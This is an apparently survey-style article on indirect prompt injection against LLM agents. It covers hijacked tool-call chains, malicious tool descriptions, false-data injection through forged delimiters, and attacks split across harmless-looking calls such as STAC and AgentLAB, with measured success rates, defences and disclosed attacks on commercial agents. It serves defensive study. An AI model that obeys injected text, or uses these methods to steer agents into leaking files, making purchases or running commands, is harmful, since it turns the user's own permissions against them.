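# Hijacked Tool-Call Chains and Delayed Tool Invocation in LLM Agents

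## How tool outputs feed an agent's next tool calls

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. The program gives the model access to tools, such as functions that search the web, read a mailbox or run code. The model outputs a call to one of these tools, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step.

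Strangers write much of the text that tools return, including emails, web pages and shared files. Because the model reads this text before choosing its next action, someone who plants instructions in it can sometimes change that action. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The agent may take the unwanted action at once, after a later message from the user, or in a later conversation. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that an attacker's email could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial office assistant, without the user clicking on anything.

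### The agent loop

A tool is an operation outside the model. The model typically sees the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that lists the arguments the tool accepts (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *The Claws in Plain Sight*). A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool and fills in its arguments, but the model does not execute the tool itself.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, divide the loop into six steps. Some agents skip two of them, a lookup in a document store and a stretch of written reasoning. What remains is a short cycle:

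1. The user's request enters the context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes. The context already holds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions.
2. The model reads the context and writes a tool call.
3. The program around the model executes the call.
4. The program appends the result, the tool output, to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and writes either another call or a final answer.

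He and colleagues put the same process into notation. Let $T_u$ be the user's task, $A_i$ the model's action at step $i$, and $O_i$ the output that came back. The context at the start of step $t$ is then

$$H_t = (T_u, A_1, O_1, \ldots, A_{t-1}, O_{t-1})$$

and the model draws its next action given that context:

$$A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, seen as a probability distribution over possible actions. An action can contain text and any number of tool calls, each a function paired with its arguments. When an action contains no tool calls, the loop stops until the user writes again.

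$H_t$ contains every earlier output, so text that arrived at step 3 can still affect the choice at step 8. The same context can also lead to different calls on different runs because the model samples its action. An attack that works once may therefore fail the next time, so researchers report success as a rate.

### An office assistant and five messages

Suppose an office assistant has four tools: it can read mail, search files, create calendar events and send mail. The user asks it to summarise five messages and add the meetings to the calendar. Colleagues wrote four of the messages. A supplier outside the company wrote the third. If everyone is honest and the model makes one call at a time, the run looks like this:

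| Step | Tool call | What the output adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read message 1 | A colleague asks for comments on a draft |
| 2 | Read message 2 | The team lead sets a planning meeting for Tuesday at 10:00 |
| 3 | Read message 3 | The supplier proposes a phone call on Thursday at 14:00 |
| 4 | Read message 4 | The personnel office reminds staff about leave forms |
| 5 | Read message 5 | The finance office sets a budget review for Friday at 9:30 |
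| 6 | Create event: planning meeting, Tuesday 10:00 | Confirmation |
| 7 | Create event: supplier call, Thursday 14:00 | Confirmation |
| 8 | Create event: budget review, Friday 9:30 | Confirmation |

At step 9 the model writes its summary, makes no call, and the run ends. The assistant never searches files or sends mail.

This is a tool-call chain, a sequence in which later calls depend on earlier outputs. The user's request did not mention a supplier, a Thursday or a number of events. The model took these details from the messages, and an assistant could not do the job without using tool outputs to choose its calls. The arguments of call 7 come straight from an outsider's text, which is correct behaviour. The supplier's message stays in the context from step 4 onwards, so the model reads it again before each of the five remaining calls and before it writes the summary.

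### Tools from many providers, and agents that direct other agents

The assistant's mail and calendar tools may come from different companies. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*). A host application runs the model, and each provider runs a server that receives the calls meant for its tools. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement for the 28 July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

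According to the Model Context Protocol architecture page, no server should read the whole conversation or see into another server, while the host keeps the full history and combines the servers' outputs. A mail server therefore never contacts a calendar server, but text from the first can still shape a call to the second because both pass through the model's context. The July 2026 version explicitly relies on the model to carry data between calls. It removed sessions at the protocol level, and a server that needs to keep state between calls can now return a handle, a reference that the model copies into the arguments of a later call.

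Some systems divide work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a research product in which a lead agent, or orchestrator, splits a question among sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own context and tools and reports its findings back. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) explains that an orchestrator can also use such reports to choose which agent to run next. For the orchestrator, a sub-agent's report works like a tool output, but any outsider's text in it now appears to come from a trusted agent. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a compliance agent that picks up an instruction from a tool output and sends the orchestrator an approval, which the orchestrator passes on without rechecking it.

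### One channel for data and instructions

The program that runs the agent can identify the source of each piece of text, including the supplier's message, which it fetched itself. But most of that information reaches the model only as more text. Wang and colleagues point out that agents hold all their inputs in a single context memory and separate the parts with written markers. The model processes everything as one sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. *LivePI* (2026) formalizes this as a single function that turns the entire context, including both the agent's own history and outside content, into one model input before each action.

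SQL injection was a similar problem in older software, and developers have largely solved it. An attacker types a database command into a form field that should hold a name, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database engine can never treat the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the tokens so far.

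He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, though he accepts that some techniques make attacks harder. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in retrieved text, or mark that text more clearly. These techniques make the model less likely to follow injected instructions but don't guarantee that it won't, so an attacker can keep looking for wordings that work.

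### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) attacked LLM applications by placing instructions in material that the applications would later retrieve for someone else. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They named their technique indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on test applications of their own. The attacker can publish a web page and wait for a search to find it, or email someone whose assistant reads the inbox.

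In the notation above, the attacker replaces one output $O_t$ with an altered version $O'_t$, without breaking into anything. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) writes the changed next call as $C'_{t+1}$. The model, task and earlier history are the same, but the altered output may lead the model to choose a different tool, fill in different arguments or interpret earlier results differently.

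Computer scientists named this kind of failure long before language models. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a licence to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. A user who had learned that file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because of the compiler's licence, and the billing data was lost. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler drawing authority from both its user and its own licence, with "no way to keep them apart".

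The office assistant is in much the same position. It acts with the user's rights over the mailbox, files and calendar, and it takes in text from both the user and the supplier. If the supplier's text leads it to send out a file, the mail server receives a properly authorised request. Unlike in the Tymshare case, where the person running the compiler misused it, the person running the assistant is the victim.

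Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging output, the system gives it another for the statistics, and the compiler uses each for its own job. This works because the compiler's code specifies which capability to use for which job. A language model that has just read six texts by different people has no similarly reliable way to track whose wishes its next call serves. David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and advises designers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do.

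### What the attacker controls

In the usual threat model, the attacker writes one item that the agent will retrieve, such as the third message in the example, but does not control the user, the system prompt, or the model. *CounterSteer* (2026) also assumes that the attacker cannot change the tool schemas or the model's generation settings, or run code on the machines that serve the model. Paul and Nandy similarly assume, for multi-agent systems, that the attacker controls content that at least one agent processes but does not control any of the agents.

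Studies differ more over what the attacker knows. He and colleagues distinguish a realistic attacker from an adaptive one. The realistic attacker cannot see the agent's design, its defences or the user's task, and so must write text that works in general. The adaptive attacker knows all of these and can watch the agent's responses and revise the text until it succeeds. The researchers think the adaptive attacker is unlikely in practice and include it as a stress test, which is much harder for a defence to pass than the realistic case.

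Outsiders can also influence tool calls legitimately. If the supplier lies about the time of the phone call, the calendar will be wrong, but the assistant has done what the user asked. He and colleagues exclude cases where the user hands over a decision entirely, such as a request to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit, but include cases where the user delegates only part of it. For example, a user may ask the assistant to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page can legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but causing the assistant to email Carol would be an attack.

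### Measuring attacks and defences

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If an attacker tries 100 versions of message 3 and the assistant mails out a confidential file in 12 of the runs, the rate is 12%.

Many studies measure it on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated environments. Its Workspace environment has email, a calendar and a cloud drive, much like the running example. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the attack text appears where an outsider could have put it, such as the body of an email. After the run, fixed code inspects the environment to see whether, for example, the email was sent (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). This avoids relying on a second language model as judge, which the same attack text might also fool.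 But because the check happens when the run ends, an attack whose instruction takes effect only in a later conversation would count as failed.

The attack success rate depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a case as a success if any one of several attacks works on it. If three differently worded attacks each succeed on a different 10 of 100 cases, each has a 10% success rate, but the combined rate is 30%. Paul and Nandy report 43% for injection through tool outputs, but they reworked attack texts that failed in early rounds, tried each type of attack on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and kept the highest rate. Their figure is therefore closer to a worst case for older systems than to an estimate for current ones.

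Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes. An agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of 0% and a utility of 0%, so neither number means much alone. Researchers measure utility both without attacks and under attack, and utility under attack has two definitions. Suppose an agent finishes the user's task in 70 of 100 attacked runs, but in 9 of those 70 it also does what the attacker wanted. *SecOPD* (2026) counts success on the user's task regardless of what else happened, which gives 70%. The original AgentDojo definition also requires that the attack had no side effects, which gives at most 61%.

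The mix of tasks in AgentDojo has also shifted. It began with 629 test cases, 240 of them in Workspace. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* uses, has 949, with 560 in Workspace. An average over all cases now mostly reflects office work, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Paul and Nandy give a rate of 2.3% for the classifier in their own defence, which means 23 flags per 1,000 harmless messages. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at this rate. If 10 messages in 10,000 are malicious, the detector flags about 230 harmless ones, so about 96% of its alarms are false even if it catches all 10 attacks. Errors also add up within a single request. If the detector checks each of the five messages in the running example and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one message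 in about 11% of entirely harmless requests.

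## How one malicious tool output redirects later calls

The harm from one malicious tool output depends on how it changes later calls. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on defending agents, distinguishes three outcomes: the agent abandons the user's request for an unrelated task, departs from it partway, or completes it but also takes unwanted actions. *SPA* (2026) instead separates attacks that change the sequence of actions from attacks that change only the values those actions carry. When tracing an attack call by call, it helps to divide further by whether the attacker changes which tool comes next, a call's arguments, the number of calls, their order, or what the agent believes to be true.

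### Five ways to alter the same chain

Without an attack, the office assistant reads five messages, creates three calendar events and writes a summary. Now suppose the supplier who wrote message 3 is hostile. Each row below shows the part of the run that changes.

| What changes | Honest chain | Altered chain |
|---|---|---|
| Next tool | Read message 3 → read message 4 → read message 5 | Read message 3 → search files for contracts → write the summary |
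| Arguments | Create event: budget review, Friday 9:30, no outside guests | Create event: budget review, Friday 9:30, supplier as guest |
| Extra call | Create three events → write the summary | Create three events → send message 5 to the supplier → write the summary |
| Order | Read all five messages → create three events | Read messages 1 to 3 → create the supplier's event → read messages 4 and 5 → create two events |
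| Facts | Team lead sets the planning meeting for Tuesday → create event for Tuesday | Part of message 3 passes for a correction from the team lead → create event for Thursday |

The user is most likely to notice the first change, because the agent leaves messages 4 and 5 unread and never adds the budget review to the calendar. When the agent makes an extra call, the calendar and summary are both correct, and only the outbox shows that something went wrong.

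A changed argument can be harder to spot because the assistant calls the same tools in the same order, so a check of tool names alone would find no difference. *SPA* gives the example of a payment that the user requested but that goes to a bank account the attacker chose, and notes that this attack needs no explicit instruction. The supplier may legitimately propose a time for its own phone call, but has no say over who attends the budget review.

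Reordering does little harm in this example, but it matters when one call is supposed to check another, as when an agent must review code before merging it.

In the last row, the assistant does what the user asked, using information that appears to come from the team lead. The categories overlap because a false fact often leads to a wrong argument. A theft may need two changes, such as a file search followed by an email. An attacker can also split a goal across several harmless-looking calls.

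### Malicious tools that join the chain

*Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues from the NDSS security symposium of February 2026, gives the attacker more power than the supplier has, because the attacker writes one of the tools that the agent's developer installs. The paper defines an agent's control flow as the order in which it executes its tools. The attack hijacks this flow through the malicious tool's description, which the model reads when it chooses a tool. The tool's output causes harm later. *SPA* treats descriptions as a separate point of attack because they can bias the model's choice before any tool has returned anything.

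The agent chooses the malicious tool because its description offers help with another tool. For example, one real tool fetches financial news but accepts only a stock ticker symbol, so the researchers added a tool that offered to turn company names into tickers. The agent called it before the news tool, even though the underlying model, GPT-4o mini, could have supplied the tickers itself. If a malicious tool instead offers to check another tool's results, the agent calls it afterwards. Some developers load tool descriptions from their own servers at run time, so a description can change after someone has approved the tool.

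Once in the chain, the malicious tool can collect data or corrupt it:

- In cross-tool harvesting, the tool defines an argument that asks for information from elsewhere in the task, and the agent fills it in. One test tool offered to check a location for a flight search and received the user's physical address.
- In cross-tool polluting, the tool falsifies what another tool receives or returns. In one run, a request for Netflix's share price became a request for Nike's. Another test tool claimed to validate stock prices and raised them by 10%.

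Li and colleagues built a program called Chord to find out how many existing tools an attacker could exploit this way. Chord writes a malicious companion for a given tool and tests it in a working agent. The researchers collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used libraries for building agents, and managed to set up and run 66 of them. Chord tried each malicious companion before and after its target, with five user requests in each position. If fewer than three of the five attempts succeeded, Chord rewrote the companion's description and tried again.

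Chord hijacked the control flow involving 50 of the 66 tools, harvested data through 48 and polluted the data of 45. The data it could harvest included medical search queries, home addresses, file paths, document contents and financial reports. A tool counted as vulnerable if just one of five attempts succeeded, but among the LangChain tools that Chord hijacked, the median success rate was 100% when the malicious tool ran first and 60% when it ran second. Polluting was less reliable, succeeding in at least two of five attempts for half of the affected tools.

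The 66 tools were ordinary, and the researchers supplied the malicious ones, so these figures do not mean that three quarters of the tools were malicious.

The hijacking success rate also depends on the model. When Li and colleagues reran the LangChain attacks with the malicious tool placed first, hijacking succeeded 75.2% of the time with GPT-4o, 57.9% with GPT-OSS 120B and 25.9% with Llama 4 Scout. They suggest stronger models are more vulnerable because they better understand how one tool depends on another. That may be right, but Llama 4 Scout often produced invalid calls or called both tools at once, so some of its apparent resistance was a failure to use the tools properly. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three are now old.

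An injection detector made almost no difference to hijacking in a smaller test on ten tools. When the malicious tool was placed first, hijacking succeeded 76.9% of the time with the detector and 77.8% without it. The detector scanned tool outputs, but the hijack came through a description that contained only an offer of relevant help.

### An output that asks for another tool's inputs

In *Mimicking the Familiar*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a theft that begins with a tool output. In their example, a user asks an agent to plan a trip to Tokyo and supplies separate logins for a hotel service and a flight service. The agent books the hotel, then calls the flight tool, which is malicious. The flight tool confirms the booking and adds a request for the agent to call it again with the hotel login. That login is still in the agent's context, so the agent can make the extra call and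 pass the hotel login to the flight tool.

The attacker in this study does not know which tools the agent used earlier, and a model can easily recognise a fixed request for "other tools' data" as suspicious. The researchers therefore built AutoCMD, a small language model that writes a request to suit the situation. They gave it examples of earlier attacks and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the theft worked and when the steps shown to the user looked normal.

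The researchers tested AutoCMD on 252 cases held back from training. The first three systems below are open benchmarks that also supplied training data. AutoCMD had not trained on the last three systems, and for these the researchers counted only runs in which the system selected the malicious tool.

| System | Data stolen | Attack exposed to the user | Stolen without exposure, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
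| ToolBench | 73.3% | 41.8% | 71.9% |
| ToolEyes | 83.4% | 27.1% | 82.4% |
| AutoGen | 95.1% | 46.6% | 88.2% |
| LangChain | 84.0% | 3.2% | 84.0% |
| KwaiAgents | 93.6% | 20.2% | 90.4% |
| QwenAgent | 89.4% | 12.8% | 80.9% |

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. On AutoGen, 46.6% of attacks were exposed, so at most 53.4% should have been both successful and hidden, yet the reported figure is 88.2%. ToolBench, ToolEyes and KwaiAgents have the same problem. The columns may use different denominators, but as reported, the theft rate is the safer figure. It is high on every system, though the models were weaker than today's (Llama 3 70B for ToolBench and ToolEyes, GPT-4 for AutoGen).

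Jiang and colleagues also tested several defences, measuring them by the combined rate in the last column. Checking whether a tool requests more than it needs cut the rate from 82.4% to 16.5% on ToolEyes, but only from 88.2% to 73.5% on AutoGen. Running each tool on generated test cases and looking for abnormal calls or data access worked better, cutting the rate to between 1.7% and 7.3% on the three open benchmarks. This works because a developer can test a tool before installing it, which isn't possible with text that hasn't been written yet, such as a future email from a supplier.

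### False data instead of instructions

The attacks so far mostly get the model to follow a request or accept an offer of help. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an attack they call agent data injection, in which the agent keeps to the user's instructions but misreads who wrote something or what has already happened.

Their starting point is that one tool output can mix trustworthy and untrustworthy data. When the office assistant reads the supplier's message, the mail system supplies the sender's address and the supplier writes the body. Choi and colleagues call the first kind trusted data, $D_T$, and the second untrusted data, $D_U$. The user's and developer's instructions are $I$, and the attacker adds some text, $D_A$, to the untrusted part. In ordinary instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the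 attacker's text were part of its instructions:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

The symbol $\|$ means that one piece of text contains or is joined to the other. In agent data injection, the model responds almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \,\|\, D_A, D_U))$$

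The instructions $I$ are the same on both sides of the second equation. The model is still trying to do the user's task.

The attack exploits delimiters, the punctuation and labels that show where one field or record ends and the next begins. The supplier writes a message whose body includes text that looks like the start of a separate message from the team lead. The mail program still treats the whole body as part of one message from the supplier, but the model may treat it as two messages. In the last row of the first table, the planning meeting moves to Thursday this way.

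An SQL injection has to match the database's syntax exactly, but language models interpret structure less strictly. Choi and colleagues found that imitated structure could mislead a model even when a conventional program would reject it, or when the tool had already escaped its characters (marked them as ordinary text). They tested six models outside an agent, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON, a common format for labelled data, and in 33.3% to 100% with web page elements.

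Choi and colleagues then added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent using GPT-5.2 with no extra defences. They succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the benchmark's 935 existing instruction attacks against the same agent. The comparison somewhat favours the new attacks because they were designed for this study, while the instruction attacks were already in the benchmark. Even so, a model can evidently get very good at ignoring injected instructions and still be easy to mislead with false data.

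A filter that looks for commands has little to detect in the false record, which contains a sender, a date and some ordinary text, just like the genuine records around it. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier that scans content before the model reads it, flagged none of the 108 data attacks, compared with 326 of the 935 instruction attacks. AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model to compare the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data attacks and referred 14 to a human, but identified the real problem in only one of those 14. In the running example, creating a planning meeting in the calendar looks correct because the user asked for one.

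Some defences aimed at the data did better. Choi and colleagues added an unpredictable code to each field name so that an attacker could not produce a convincing copy. This reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of legitimate tasks, compared with 86.5% before. Most of the remaining attacks added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an invented payment in a bank history it was adding up. Strictly tracking untrusted data through the whole run stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of legitimate tasks.

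The attacker also needs to know how the agent formats its data. This is easy to find out for open-source tools and for programs that run on the attacker's own computer. It is harder when the format exists only on the model provider's servers. In that case, the researchers had to trick the model into revealing it.

### How well current models resist immediate attacks

The 0.2% rate for GPT-5.2 comes from a fixed set of attacks. Attackers can try many wordings, and tests that allow for this give higher figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 4.7% of the time. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The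 lower figure suggests that the model consistently resisted some attack goals, while repeated attempts eventually achieved others. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

Newer Claude models resist these attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. The attacks may have changed since the Opus 4.5 test, so the older figures aren't exactly comparable, but the drop from about a third after ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2% after 15 for Opus 5 is large enough to suggest real progress.

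Attack success rates also vary with the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

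Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. For browser agents using Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and extended reasoning off, no attack worked in any of the 129 test environments. A low published rate may therefore describe the whole product, so a developer who connects the same model to different software may not get the same protection.

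The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers can also choose scenarios that the test did not include.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those two newer models, says that resistance to indirect injection improved again. Anthropic announced their successors on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A system card is the developer's account of how it tested a model, so most of the detailed evidence on Claude comes from the company that sells it, even when an outside firm designed the benchmark.

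Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only attacks through connectors to outside services, and used attacks OpenAI already knew about. A buyer cannot tell from a good score on that test how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts. The GPT-5.2 results also show that a low rate for injected instructions does not imply a low rate for false data.

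### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers have shown that some of these attacks work on products that people use. Choi and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of agent data injection:

- A product review made web agents click the wrong button. The review contained a false page element with the same reference number as the shop's "Buy Now" button, so an agent that was only summarising reviews made a purchase. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser.
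- A comment on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, appeared to come from a project's maintainer. Coding agents that had instructions to apply only the maintainer's fix ran the attacker's command on the user's computer.
- A description of a proposed code change contained a false record of a tool call, which appeared to have already fetched the new code and returned something harmless. The agents reviewed that harmless code and merged the change without fetching the real code. In this case, a false fact removed a necessary call from the chain.

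The second and third attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Gemini CLI. All three coding agents asked for the user's approval before running commands, but the explanations they showed relied on the same false information. Claude in Chrome also asked for confirmation but didn't identify the element it was about to click. The click attack failed against another browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, because Atlas gives page elements random reference numbers that the attacker could not predict.

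The researchers carried out these attacks themselves and reported them to the companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports. The attacks show that the products were vulnerable when tested, but they are not evidence that criminals had used the same methods or that customers had lost money.

The evidence that criminals use malicious tools is also indirect. Li and colleagues say that agent developers often import tools in bundles, that community contributors write many of these tools, and that some platforms publish tools without vetting them. These practices would give an attacker ways to get a malicious tool installed. But Chord looked for legitimate tools that an attacker could exploit, not for malicious tools already in circulation, so its results cannot show how often criminals use this route.

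## Attacks split across several harmless-looking calls

An agent can do harm through a series of calls that each look harmless. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents, calls this a compositional attack, in which each operation can be legitimate and the harm comes from their order, arguments and authorisation. Splitting an attack this way gets it past checks that examine one call at a time. It can also make the model more likely to comply, because each call seems to follow naturally from the last.

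### From a calendar entry to a leaked contract

Suppose the supplier who wrote message 3 wants a confidential contract from the company's files. A blunt instruction to mail the contract would have nothing to do with the summary or the calendar, and a current model would probably ignore it. The supplier can instead word the invitation to Thursday's phone call so that it seems incomplete without the contract. If the assistant falls for this, the run includes these calls:

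| Call | How it looks on its own | What it adds to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Read message 3 | The user asked for it | Brings the supplier's text into the context |
| Search files for the contract | A read-only search of the user's own files, apparently to fill in the calendar entry | Brings the contract into the context |
| Create event: supplier call, Thursday 14:00 | The user asked for it | Makes the contract seem part of arranging the call |
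| Send the contract to the supplier | A reply to a business contact about a meeting | Takes the contract outside the company |

The file search leaks nothing, since its results go only to the assistant. But once the assistant has found the contract, mailing it in the last call looks like finishing a job already started.

A check that judges each call alone has a basic problem here. Call the check $c$, with $c(a) = 1$ when it accepts call $a$. It lets a run through when

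$$c(a_1) = c(a_2) = \cdots = c(a_n) = 1$$

If every call in an attack also occurs in some legitimate run, a check that judges each call separately must either accept the attack or block legitimate work. For example, a rule that stops an attacker from sending a contract to a supplier would also stop a user who wants to send it.

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) builds this problem into a benchmark whose harmless and harmful tasks use the same 32 tools. For example, the same tool posts test-coverage figures to Slack, a workplace chat service, in a harmless task and database credentials in a harmful one. Blocking the tool would stop both, so a useful check has to track where the data came from.

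A model won't necessarily misuse a dangerous combination of tools, though. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) tested combinations of skills, which are packaged instructions that a user can add to an agent. Three Claude models attempted forbidden calls in 17 of 81 trials, but in a control experiment the specific pairing of skills did not raise the risk. None of the 27 trials with injected instructions led to a forbidden call. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 10.5% at the 95% confidence level.

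### STAC: the attacker is the user

*STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), by Li, He and colleagues (2025), is the best-known test of split attacks. In one example, the attacker destroys a document with three requests. The agent compresses the document into an archive, deletes the original because a copy exists, and then deletes all archive files to save space. Each request sounds like ordinary housekeeping, but the last one removes the only remaining copy.

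The researchers generated such attacks automatically:

1. A language model writes a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful.
2. A verifier, also a language model, runs each call in the test environment and repairs any that fail.
3. Another model writes innocent-looking user requests that lead to every call except the last. These requests and the tools' outputs become the history of a conversation.
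4. A planner continues that conversation with the agent under test and has up to three messages to obtain the final call.

The agent under test therefore received a history in which it appeared to have made the early calls, although it had not. Li and colleagues argue that a real attacker could forge such a history, for example through a compromised account or software that accepts old message logs.

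They produced 483 cases and tested them on eight models, including GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 405B. The models rarely refused, and the average attack success rate was 80.0% after the planner's first message and 91.2% after the third. GPT-4.1 reached 93.4%. Magistral-Small had the lowest rate, 77.8%, partly because it sometimes couldn't finish the task.

The chain explains only part of this success. Li and colleagues also tested 390 of the cases with a single message and no earlier conversation. This worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, so the history added about 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1 both helped generate the attacks and judged the results, and the researchers ran each condition only once.

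Success was much lower on real tool servers, where the attacker could see the tools' descriptions but not the data behind them. On 32 tasks with GPT-4.1, prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time and improvised attacks 12.5%. The test was small, but it is closer to what an outside attacker would face.

In STAC's threat model, the attacker is the user and cannot change tools or insert text into their outputs, so none of these figures measures hijacking by a tool output. An agent should normally do what its user asks, which gives this attacker an advantage the supplier lacks.

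Li and colleagues also wrote a defence, a system prompt that tells the agent to weigh harms and benefits across the whole conversation before each call. On GPT-4.1, it cut the success rate of the planner's first message from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third message, the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without a defence. With ToolShield, which adds safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks in the same environments, the rate after three messages was lower, at 78.1%.

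The attack's final success rate against the reasoning prompt fell from 86.7% to 79.5% when the planner knew the exact wording of the defence. The planner had started trying to argue its way past the defence instead of quietly continuing the conversation, which gave the agent new reasons to refuse. An attacker could ignore the extra information, so 86.7% is the better guide to the risk.

A system prompt still leaves the judgement to the agent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) instead trains a separate monitor on STAC chains. The monitor's training labels depend on whether all the calls so far together produce a malicious outcome, which suits split attacks better than labelling each call separately.

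### AgentLAB: splitting an injection into stages

The AgentLAB benchmark includes attackers who control what the agent reads as well as attackers who are users. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, released it in February 2026 with 644 test cases in 28 environments. It has five attack types:

| Attack type | Attacker | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | User | Persuades the agent, over several messages, to do a harmful task |
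| Tool chaining | User | Leads the agent through harmless-looking calls, as in STAC |
| Objective drifting | Environment | Gradually changes the agent's aim through the text it reads |
| Task injection | Environment | Adds the attacker's task to the user's |
| Memory poisoning | Environment | Plants text that the agent stores and later retrieves |

Only the three environment attacks resemble the supplier's position. In an example of objective drifting, text in the search results and product pages favoured premium goods, and a shopping agent told to buy cheaply paid $49.99 for a T-shirt when a suitable one cost $13.71.

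Task injection is closest to the contract example. The attacker wants the agent to go from a call that serves the user, $a$, to one that serves the attacker, $a^*$. Because a direct jump often looks irrelevant to the user's task, the attacker adds an intermediate call, $\hat{a}$:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \hat{a} \;\rightarrow\; a^*$$

In one of the paper's examples, $a$ creates a calendar event, $\hat{a}$ searches the mailbox and $a^*$ sends an email. The mailbox search provides a reason for the email, much as the file search does in the supplier example.

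Jiang and colleagues compared this staged attack with a one-shot attack, in which a single message tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. They also tested the staged attack with a detector running that scans tool outputs for malicious instructions. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | One-shot attack | Staged attack | Staged attack with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% | 6.9% |
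| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% | 35.4% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% | 13.8% |
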